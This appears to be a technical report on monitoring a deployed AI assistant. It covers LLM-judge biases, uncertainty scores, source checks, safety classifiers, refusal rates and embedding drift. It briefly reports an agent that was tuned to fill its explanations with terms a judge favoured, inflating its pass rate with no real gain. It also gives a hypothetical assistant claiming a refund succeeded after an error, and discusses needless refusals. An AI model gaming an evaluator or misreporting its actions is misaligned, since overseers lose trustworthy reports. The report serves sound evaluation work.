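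*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on judges for contracts and computer code, describes an automated tool that was meant to improve a judge's prompt but deleted the scoring criteria. The judge's replies then no longer contained scores, and the surrounding software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so a constant score was more accurate than the judge had been. Monitoring software should record an unreadable verdict as missing, never as a pass or a middling score.

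The sample prompt asks for reasons before the verdict because a model writes its reply in order, so reasons that come after the verdict can only justify a choice already made. Wahi tested the effect of this order on 54 collections of code. With each of four rewrites of the scoring instructions, the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 23 to 25 collections. Moving the explanation ahead of the score raised this to 28, only three more than with the original prompt. The evidence is modest because the gain is small and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. But a company that already asks for reasons can make the change at no extra cost.

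### Order, length and tone

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each prompt contained a question and two answers, one known to be better. The researchers altered the prompts in a way that should not affect the judge's choice, then counted how often the choice changed. They also sent the unaltered prompts twice so they could subtract the changes that happened by chance.

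| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

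*Verdicts changed per 100, beyond those that changed by chance.*

Order bias was the best-known weakness of early judges. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. The bias has nearly disappeared from the newer judges in the table, but not from every recent model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released up to March 2026 and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The last two were also among the most repeatable judges, so a judge that gives the same verdict on every run may be repeating the same mistake.

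The usual remedy for order bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A monitoring judge doesn't need this because it can judge responses one at a time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, avoided order bias by putting each response in its own prompt.

Some early LLM judges favoured padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges in the table mark them down. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. This is consistent with a penalty for padding, because naturally longer answers often contain more information, whereas the artificial padding only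 repeated what was there. All the judges in the table had instructions to ignore length but still penalised padding, so such instructions aren't a reliable remedy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several remedies and warns that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not work on another's. It also found a bias towards certain formatting, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on its scale before any remedy.

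Tone had the largest effect on the newer judges. The rewrites were cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and nearly all the changed verdicts occurred when the better answer had the emotional tone. One angry maths answer began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A support company would want its courtesy judge to fail a reply in that tone, but its refund judge should pass it if the refund deadline is right. The rewrites may have made the answers less clear, and some of the invented citations were implausible, so not every changed verdict is a mistake.

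In all these tests, judges compared two answers, and the results may not carry over to grading one answer at a time. For example, judges strongly prefer an assertive answer to an equally correct but hedged one when they see both, but this preference largely disappears when they grade each answer alone.

Persuasive explanations affect judges' yes-or-no verdicts on individual answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can process images as well as text. Adding a plausible explanation reduced the share of correct answers they rejected by about 11 percentage points, but they also accepted more wrong ones. On average, they became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling right from wrong. When such a judge is used to flag wrong answers, the explanations raise its specificity and lower its sensitivity.

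Operators may be tempted by the low cost of typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that came into use in autumn 2026. These models return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $4 with a typical decision model and $150 with a typical 2026 LLM judge. All eight decision models they tested had a clear order bias, which changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100, and all eight reacted strongly to emotional tone. Decision models also give no written reasons for staff to read. Nobody has yet run the same set of tests on decision models grading single answers.

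### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Small changes in a prompt's wording seem to have little effect on average accuracy. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) repeated its single-answer tests with rephrased instructions and found no meaningful difference. Wahi's four rewrites also made little difference.

Tuning a judge's prompt on a few examples is risky because the judge may do worse on other examples. Wahi's judge agreed exactly with the human scores on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. A company should therefore measure its judge's error rates on conversations it did not use to write the prompt.

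Judges also sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt again. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompt twice, the 2026 judges repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on general user requests and at least 97% on maths and science questions. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random their wording is, though some of the newest don't let users change it. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1.

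Random errors inflate the measured failure rate when failures are rare. If an otherwise perfect judge had 2% of its verdicts reversed at random, two runs would still agree 96% of the time, but a true failure rate of 1% would be measured as about 3%. Krumdick and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by running each judgment five times and taking the majority verdict, but repetition can't remove a bias that affects every run.

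### Judging whether an answer is correct

LLM judges are worse at judging correctness than at ignoring style. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, presenting the answers for each question in both orders, and it accepted the wrong answers in 14 of the 20 trials. Asking it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately.

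Krumdick and colleagues tested the problem on a larger scale. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, with and without the reference answers.

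The results below use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0.

| Judge and reference | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, its own answer as reference | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o, expert reference | 0.59 | 0.81 |
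| Qwen 2.5 7B, no reference | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, expert reference | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers with close to chance accuracy on questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its own wrong answers didn't help. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, judged more accurately with expert references than GPT-4o did without them.

A wrong reference can be worse than none. When the researchers altered the expert answers to make them wrong, average kappa across the judges fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question. The reference answers that came with MT-Bench, written by GPT-4, contained such mistakes: 15 of the 40 that the researchers checked had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. GPT-4o's answers worked almost as well as the experts' once people had confirmed they were correct, so a company can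 have a model draft its references as long as someone checks them.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found the same weakness in checks on tool calls, the instructions an assistant sends to other software, such as a request to refund a certain amount. Replacing one value in the reference with a wrong one made four judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often on two of the benchmarks. If the support company forgot to update the refund limit in the judge's reference, such a judge would start failing correct refunds.

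The models in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, but studies from 2026 report similar results. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human labels where the researchers had them. The 85% figure is the most extreme result, so it doesn't show how often a typical judge is wrong.

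An LLM judge can be inaccurate even when it has the answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell materials. Without the key, two small judges could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With it, Qwen3-8B agreed with the correct verdict 85% of the time but still accepted 17% of the wrong answers. It marked 32.5% of all the answers correct, although its error rates imply that only about 21% were.

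### What to show the judge when no reference exists

Nobody writes a reference answer for each of the support company's 100,000 daily conversations, but the company can show the judge the material that the assistant was supposed to use, such as the refund policy.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measures how much it helps to let an LLM judge read the passages an assistant retrieved. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they did not give the cost, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. The same judge flagged the error when it could also read the passages.

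The researchers then compared three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labeled by whether a source supports them. The scores they report convert to a Youden's J of 0.13 to 0.17 when the judges saw only the claim, and 0.55 to 0.59 when they also saw the source. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

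Extra material can help an LLM judge, but the wrong material can make it less accurate. In news summarization, giving the judge the original article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Many different summaries can be good, so a judge that compares a summary with one example may object to harmless differences. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

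The judge doesn't need the whole source either. With only the most relevant 11%, it still caught 98% of the errors that it caught with the full text. Making the judge cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, which is why the sample prompt asks for the deciding sentence of the policy. Telling the judge the task's requirements reduced false complaints even more. These direct measurements are more reliable than the theory behind the study, because only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers tested met the standard they had set in advance.

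For tasks with several acceptable answers, a checklist can work better than a reference answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 typed decision models. With a reference answer, 11 of them scored 90% to 93% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, and statistically tied with Claude Opus. On a test of following precise instructions, the small model Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

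### Where judges do match people

Strong judges can do very well without a reference. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct verdict 96% of the time (kappa 0.875), while GPT-4o agreed 67% of the time (kappa 0.31). The difference fits the pattern in *No Free Labels*, because a newer model can solve more of the questions itself.

The same judges look much more alike on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. The best of the 21 reached about 85% agreement, but no judge's kappa was above 0.51. Part of the gap between the two measures probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. Disagreement between people limits both figures.

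Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with people on 88.3% of them. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, often because they were correct but lacked detail, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. That gives it a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 85% for detecting failures. A judge like this would miss few of the support assistant's failures, but with a true failure rate of 1% it would flag about 16% of conversations.

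The reliability of LLM safety judges also varies by type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested reference-free judges and found them fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence but unreliable on financial advice. A judge can usually recognise violent content from the text alone, but may need to know the rules or the customer's circumstances to tell that financial advice is unsafe.

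LLM judges tend to do well when they are given the evidence they need or can solve the problem themselves. A more capable judge may be better at checking a calculation in a support reply, but it can't verify a company's current refund deadline unless someone supplies it.

### Which biases create a false trend

A constant bias in the judge makes the measured failure rate too high or too low, but the company can still see whether the rate is rising. For example, if the judge always fails a certain share of good replies because of their formatting, those errors affect every week's rate similarly. Weekly rates are comparable only while the judge, the assistant and the mix of requests stay the same.

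A new version of the assistant can break that condition and make a better model look worse, as in the earlier example, or a worse one look better. Suppose a new model adds a persuasive explanation to every reply, and the judge becomes more lenient, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and its specificity rises from 97% to 98%. If the true failure rate rises by half at the same time, from 1% to 1.5%, the failure rate on the dashboard still falls from 3.87% to 3.17%. A change in the length of replies could mislead the company in the same way.

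Wahi saw a false improvement of this kind when an automated tool rewrote an agent's prompt. The tool made the agent fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

Switching models may also introduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they had too little data to establish a bias. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, especially without an expert's reference answer. Self-preference may not explain all of that difference, because a model that answers a question wrongly probably lacks the relevant knowledge and would also struggle to spot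 the mistake in someone else's answer.

Using a judge from a different company may not be enough to prevent self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favor its own answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, and models from different companies can write in similar ways. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, checked for self-preference after GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models. Two judges from other companies also ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its lead was smaller than the random variation between runs, so the check could neither confirm nor rule out a bias.

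The same study shows that a judge can miss most of a quality difference that human raters see. It tested a chatbot that helps university students postpone exams. The deployed version used a compressed copy of a small Llama model, and the researchers compared it with an uncompressed copy on 43 questions. Three people scored correctness out of 2, and their average was 1.24 for the compressed copy and 1.43 for the uncompressed one. GPT-5.4's averages were 1.44 and 1.48 (the second is a mean of three runs), so it scored the compressed copy 0.20 above the human average but the uncompressed copy only 0.05 above. An operator who relied on the judge to decide whether the compressed copy was good enough would have seen almost no loss of quality. The sample was small, and the two copies ran on different software, so compression may not be the only cause of the difference.

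## Experiments on uncertainty scores, source checks and safety classifiers

A company can also monitor its assistant with checks that measure something narrower than quality, without asking a second model for an overall verdict. It can calculate an uncertainty score for each reply from the assistant's model, compare each claim in a reply with the retrieved documents, run a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or write code that catches cut-off replies and failed tool calls.

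Most experiments on uncertainty scores report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get lower uncertainty scores than correct ones. For a yes-or-no metric, AUROC equals (1 + J) / 2, so the support company's judge, with a J of 0.87, would have an AUROC of about 0.94. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a score with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false flags when failures are rare.

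### Token probability and perplexity

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity turns the probabilities of the tokens in a reply into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If every token in a reply has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one token in a four-token reply is instead a refund deadline with a probability of 0.2, the perplexity rises to 1.62. In a 100-token reply, the same deadline raises it only to 1.13, even though the deadline matters most to the customer, because perplexity averages over all the tokens.

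Perplexity takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But the provider has to release them, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 do not expose them. For closed models, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the finished answer through a separate open-weight model. The score then measures how predictable the text is to that second model, which may have no information about the company's refund policy.

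*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested perplexity as a substitute for an LLM judge's score on eight datasets with human ratings. For criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. On step-by-step reasoning tasks, its correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for judges given full scoring instructions. Perplexity is therefore better suited to detecting garbled text than errors such as a wrong refund deadline.

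Results on newer models vary widely. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, with answers from two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using references. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.76 on question answering and 0.54 to 0.64 on news summaries. On tool calls, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83 for three of the models and 0.66 for the smallest.

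In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found that the same score can work on one commercial model and fail on another. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a score equivalent to perplexity reached 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that switched models could lose most of the metric's value without an error message. Using only the least probable token avoids the averaging problem. This helped on Python code written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76, compared with 0.58 for an average over all tokens), but not on GPT-4o's code.

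### Agreement between repeated samples

A model that is guessing will often guess differently when asked again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score that ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its wording.
2. Put two answers in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other.
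3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return shoes bought in a sale, and the company samples ten answers. Seven give 30 days in various wordings, two give 14 days, and one says that sale shoes can't be returned. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

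Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30. This version only counts answers, so it also works with closed models. A fuller version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

The method takes a lot of computation. Sampling ten replies for each of the support company's 100,000 daily conversations would mean generating a million extra replies a day, and grouping them takes up to 55 comparisons per conversation, whereas an LLM judge needs one call per conversation.

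Across 30 combinations of datasets and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated by treating every wording as a different answer. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now old. The researchers also withheld the passages that accompanied some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. A support assistant that retrieves the refund policy before answering does have a passage to work from.

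Chauhan and colleagues tested newer models, with ten samples per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the short answers by comparing them with references, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on at least 96% of a sample of 400. These are the AUROCs for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Model grades its own answer | Best trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
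| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Questions that link several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Maths problems (BigMath) | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Questions about a supplied passage (DROP) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy did well on short facts, which the model either remembers or has to guess. It did worst on questions about a supplied passage, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.67 for all four models in the study. This was the task most like answering from a refund policy. A model may misread a passage the same way every time, in which case its wrong answers have low entropy.

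The last column is for a small classifier that combines many scores and is trained on labelled answers. The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 labels. But the models in these tests got at least 6% of answers wrong, and usually far more. A random sample of 100 conversations from the support assistant would contain about one failure, which is too few to train on.

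Li and colleagues found semantic entropy less accurate than perplexity for all four models they tested, both on question answering and on answers based on retrieved documents, even though it required generating five extra answers each time. This may be partly because semantic entropy depends on the question and not on the particular reply. In the shoe example, it is 0.80 whether the customer was told they had 30 days or that returns were impossible. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares the reply the customer received with the other samples. One version beat semantic entropy on both kinds of task for all four models, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.74.

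*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that AUROC generally rises with the number of samples. Using a complex method to compare the samples may matter less. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), simple word overlap between samples scored 0.84 on trivia answers from Llama 3.2 3B, while semantic entropy scored 0.69. That gap could be due to chance, because the model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, but it still gives a company reason to try word overlap first, since it takes less compute.

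### Why a consistently wrong model scores well

Semantic entropy is calculated only from the sizes of the groups. If all ten samples give the same wrong deadline for returning shoes, such as 60 days, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct one. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary mistakes and said that it does not help with systematic ones.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong, then separated the mistakes that the model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying mistakes but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Token probability did little better on the repeated mistakes, at 0.46 to 0.63.

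Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many that they repeated every time. If this pattern holds for today's models, sample agreement will detect a smaller share of the remaining errors each time a company upgrades to a larger model. Comparing answers with those of a different model can help detect repeated mistakes. The larger Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made one every time.

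In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested withholding a model's most uncertain answers. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate among the remaining answers below 15% unless nearly all answers were withheld. Stricter cut-offs didn't help because many of the wrong answers had almost no entropy. Adding a classifier trained on labelled answers lowered this minimum error rate.

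Uncertainty scores also depend on the type of question. *Why Don't You Know?* uses 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacks necessary information. When several answers were acceptable, the samples differed and the uncertainty scores rose, even if every sample was correct. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.62. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence, which did best on single-answer questions at 0.92, fell to 0.63.

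Incomplete questions had the opposite effect. None of the five models asked for clarification more than 3.5% of the time. They usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so a customer who asks "Can I still return it?" might get a consistent answer about the wrong product. In a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, uncertainty scores were again less accurate on such questions. These effects also make average uncertainty a less reliable alarm, because the average will rise if more customers ask for gift ideas, even if the replies are as good as before.

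In long answers, one invented claim can make the next look certain. For example, an assistant that has invented a loyalty discount may confidently explain how to claim it. Using four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that immediately followed it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were almost four times as common as the first ones.

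### Checking claims against retrieved documents

A source check splits the reply into claims, then uses a model to decide whether the retrieved documents support each claim, contradict it or don't mention it.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a checker for biomedical answers, defines faithfulness as the share of claims that the source supports and the hallucination rate as the share it contradicts. If a refund reply makes five claims, and the policy supports three, contradicts one and does not mention one, its faithfulness is 60% and its hallucination rate is 20%. The unmentioned claim lowers faithfulness but does not count as a hallucination, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. The checker also separately counts errors in safety-critical claims, such as those about a drug's side effects. The support company could do the same for amounts and deadlines, because a reply with one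 wrong deadline and nine supported claims about minor details would still have a faithfulness of 90%.

Splitting a reply into claims takes one model call, and checking five claims against three passages takes 15 comparisons. A small entailment model, trained only to decide whether one text follows from another, can make these comparisons with little compute. In their work on what judges need to see, Kumar and colleagues found that such a model detected 92.7% of the errors in answers based on a source. An LLM judge given the same source detected 91.5% and had more false positives. On summaries, which reword their source heavily, the entailment model was almost useless, with a J of 0.04.

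An answer can also get a high faithfulness score by saying very little. "You can return the shoes" may be fully supported, but it leaves out that the customer must not have worn them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measures coverage, the share of relevant facts that the answer states correctly, and combines it with the share of claims that are accurate. The study's answers described motor races, and the race data supplied a complete list of facts. The support company would have to write its own list for each common question.

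A reply can also be faithful to its source but wrong. Suppose the company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on Monday, but the old policy page stays in the assistant's document store. On Tuesday the assistant tells a customer they have 30 days. The source check passes the reply because the retrieved page supports it. Semantic entropy is probably close to zero because all ten samples would be based on the same page, and perplexity is low because the model is copying the number from that page.

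| | True today | False today |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved page supports the claim** | Correct reply; the check passes it | Outdated page; the check passes it |
| **Retrieved page does not support the claim** | Correct from the model's own knowledge; the check flags it | Invented claim; the check flags it |

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of answers about places, partly separates these cases by recording where each claim came from and whether it is correct. But it checks claims taken from the supplied briefing only against that briefing, so claims from an outdated briefing would still pass. To catch the old refund policy, the company has to check the document itself.

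### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier can return a separate probability for each kind of harm, such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was an early LLM-based classifier for chat assistants. A classifier processes each text in a single pass, which takes much less computation than sampling ten replies. Developers test classifiers on texts labelled harmful or harmless and report precision and sensitivity.

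The reported precision may not hold on live traffic, because test collections usually contain a far higher share of harmful text than a support chat does. Suppose 0.05% of the support company's conversations contain signs of suicidal thinking, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages. That is 50 conversations a day. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 45 of them, along with about 1,000 conversations that contain no such signs, for a precision of about 4%. On a test set that was half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of almost 99%.

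As with the judge, false flags would hide a trend. If the number of such conversations doubled, the daily count of flags would rise only from about 1,045 to 1,089.

The results also depend on which text the classifier reads. Flags on customers' messages measure what customers are sending, so a rise in them doesn't mean that the assistant is getting worse. A classifier that reads replies alone misses failures that are harmful only in context, such as a reply about delivery times to a customer who has just mentioned suicide. The classifier has to read both messages together to find that failure.

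Naveed and colleagues list toxicity and policy compliance among the properties that companies monitor. They found that most evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from vendor claims and other non-academic sources, so operators have little independent evidence for choosing a product. A company would therefore need to measure a classifier's errors on its own conversations.

### Refusals

The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the assistant refuses. The needless-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that it refuses. Suppose that 2,000 of the support company's 100,000 daily requests deserve a refusal, such as requests for another customer's address. Three versions of the assistant could then behave as follows:

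| Version | Refuses, of 2,000 improper requests | Refuses, of 98,000 acceptable requests | Refusal rate | Needless-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 500 | 1,500 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Versions A and B have the same refusal rate, but B gives out most of the addresses and turns away 15 times as many ordinary customers. Version C has the best needless-refusal rate because it never refuses anything. To tell the three apart, the company needs both the needless-refusal rate and the share of improper requests that the assistant fulfils. The plain refusal rate also changes with the mix of requests, so a wave of attempted fraud would raise it even if the assistant handled every request correctly.

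Code can count stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it will miss a refusal worded as a polite suggestion to phone the support team. Even a perfect count of refusals would not show which were needless, because that depends on the request. A company could address this by regularly testing the assistant on requests whose correct treatment is already known. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 that a model should refuse. A support company could write its own version, with prompts such as a customer asking how to kill a subscription. Such a set requires no labels from live traffic, but it covers only the misunderstandings that staff thought of.

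### Fixed checks

Code can settle some failures exactly, because the rule itself defines what counts as one.

| Check | How code decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The reply lacks a required field or does not follow the required structure | A wrong value in the right field |
| Truncation | The log shows that the model reached its length limit | A reply that stops too early for another reason |
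| Tool call | The tool returned an error, or the call broke the tool's rules | A valid refund on the wrong order |
| Document version | The retrieved policy is not the current version | A mistake in the current policy |

If the code is right, each check has 100% sensitivity and specificity for what it tests. The company can count all the cut-off replies at almost no cost instead of estimating the number. The last check would also have caught the outdated return period that the uncertainty scores and the source check missed, provided the company records which version is current.

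The checks should cover the assistant's intermediate steps as well as its final reply. Naveed and colleagues note that a final response can hide loops, unnecessary tool calls, invalid arguments and unsafe actions. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that a refund has gone through after the payment system returned an error, and the reply would look normal to anyone who had not seen the log.

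Fixed checks record events exactly, but they are only a proxy for quality. For example, if a refund call fails and the assistant's retry succeeds, the customer may notice only a short delay.

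## Experiments on embedding drift as a warning of worse answers

Embedding drift is measured across the traffic as a whole, unlike judges, uncertainty scores and source checks, which apply to individual replies. Producing an embedding takes far less computation than having an LLM grade a reply, but it is harder to tell whether a change in the conversations means the answers have got worse.

### How to measure the difference between two windows

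The support company would first choose a reference window, such as 1,000 conversations from a week when staff were happy with the assistant, and a current window, such as 1,000 conversations from yesterday. An embedding model would then turn each conversation into a list of several hundred numbers.

The simplest comparison is to average the embeddings in each window and measure the distance between the two averages. This misses changes that cancel out. For example, if half the customers become angrier and the other half more cheerful, the average may not change.

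Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also detects differences in spread and shape. It compares the similarity of conversations within each window with their similarity across the two windows:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two different conversations from the reference window, *y* and *y*′ are two from the current window, and *k* is a similarity score:

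*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

The similarity score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as embeddings get further apart. Analysts usually base *σ* on the median distance between embeddings. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each window and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20. If both windows come from the same distribution, MMD² is zero apart from random noise.

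A company can also train a classifier to guess which window a conversation came from. It trains the classifier on half of each window and tests it on the other half. With windows of equal size, an accuracy close to 50% means the classifier can't tell the windows apart.

Binned comparisons first sort the conversations into groups, such as topics or clusters of similar embeddings, and then compare each group's share of the traffic. The population stability index (PSI) does this with the following sum, where *p* is a group's share in the reference window and *q* is its share now:

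PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q* / *p*)

If refund questions rise from 20% to 30% of traffic and everything else falls from 80% to 70%, PSI is about 0.05. A common rule of thumb is to treat any PSI below 0.1 as stable, so a team following it would ignore this change.

For a single continuous number, such as the length of a reply, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of replies used to be under 50 words and 55% are now, and no other length shows a bigger gap, the KS statistic is 0.15. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that LLMs recommend, commercial LLM monitoring tools have converged on KS tests for continuous metrics and PSI for discrete ones. To use KS on embeddings, an analyst tests each of the several hundred numbers in an embedding separately and makes the threshold for each test much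 stricter to compensate for running so many tests.

### How a permutation test sets the threshold

An MMD² of 0.20 means little on its own. A permutation test shows how large a value chance alone could produce:

1. Calculate MMD² for the two windows.
2. Pool all 2,000 conversations, shuffle them and split them into two random groups of 1,000.
3. Calculate MMD² for the random groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

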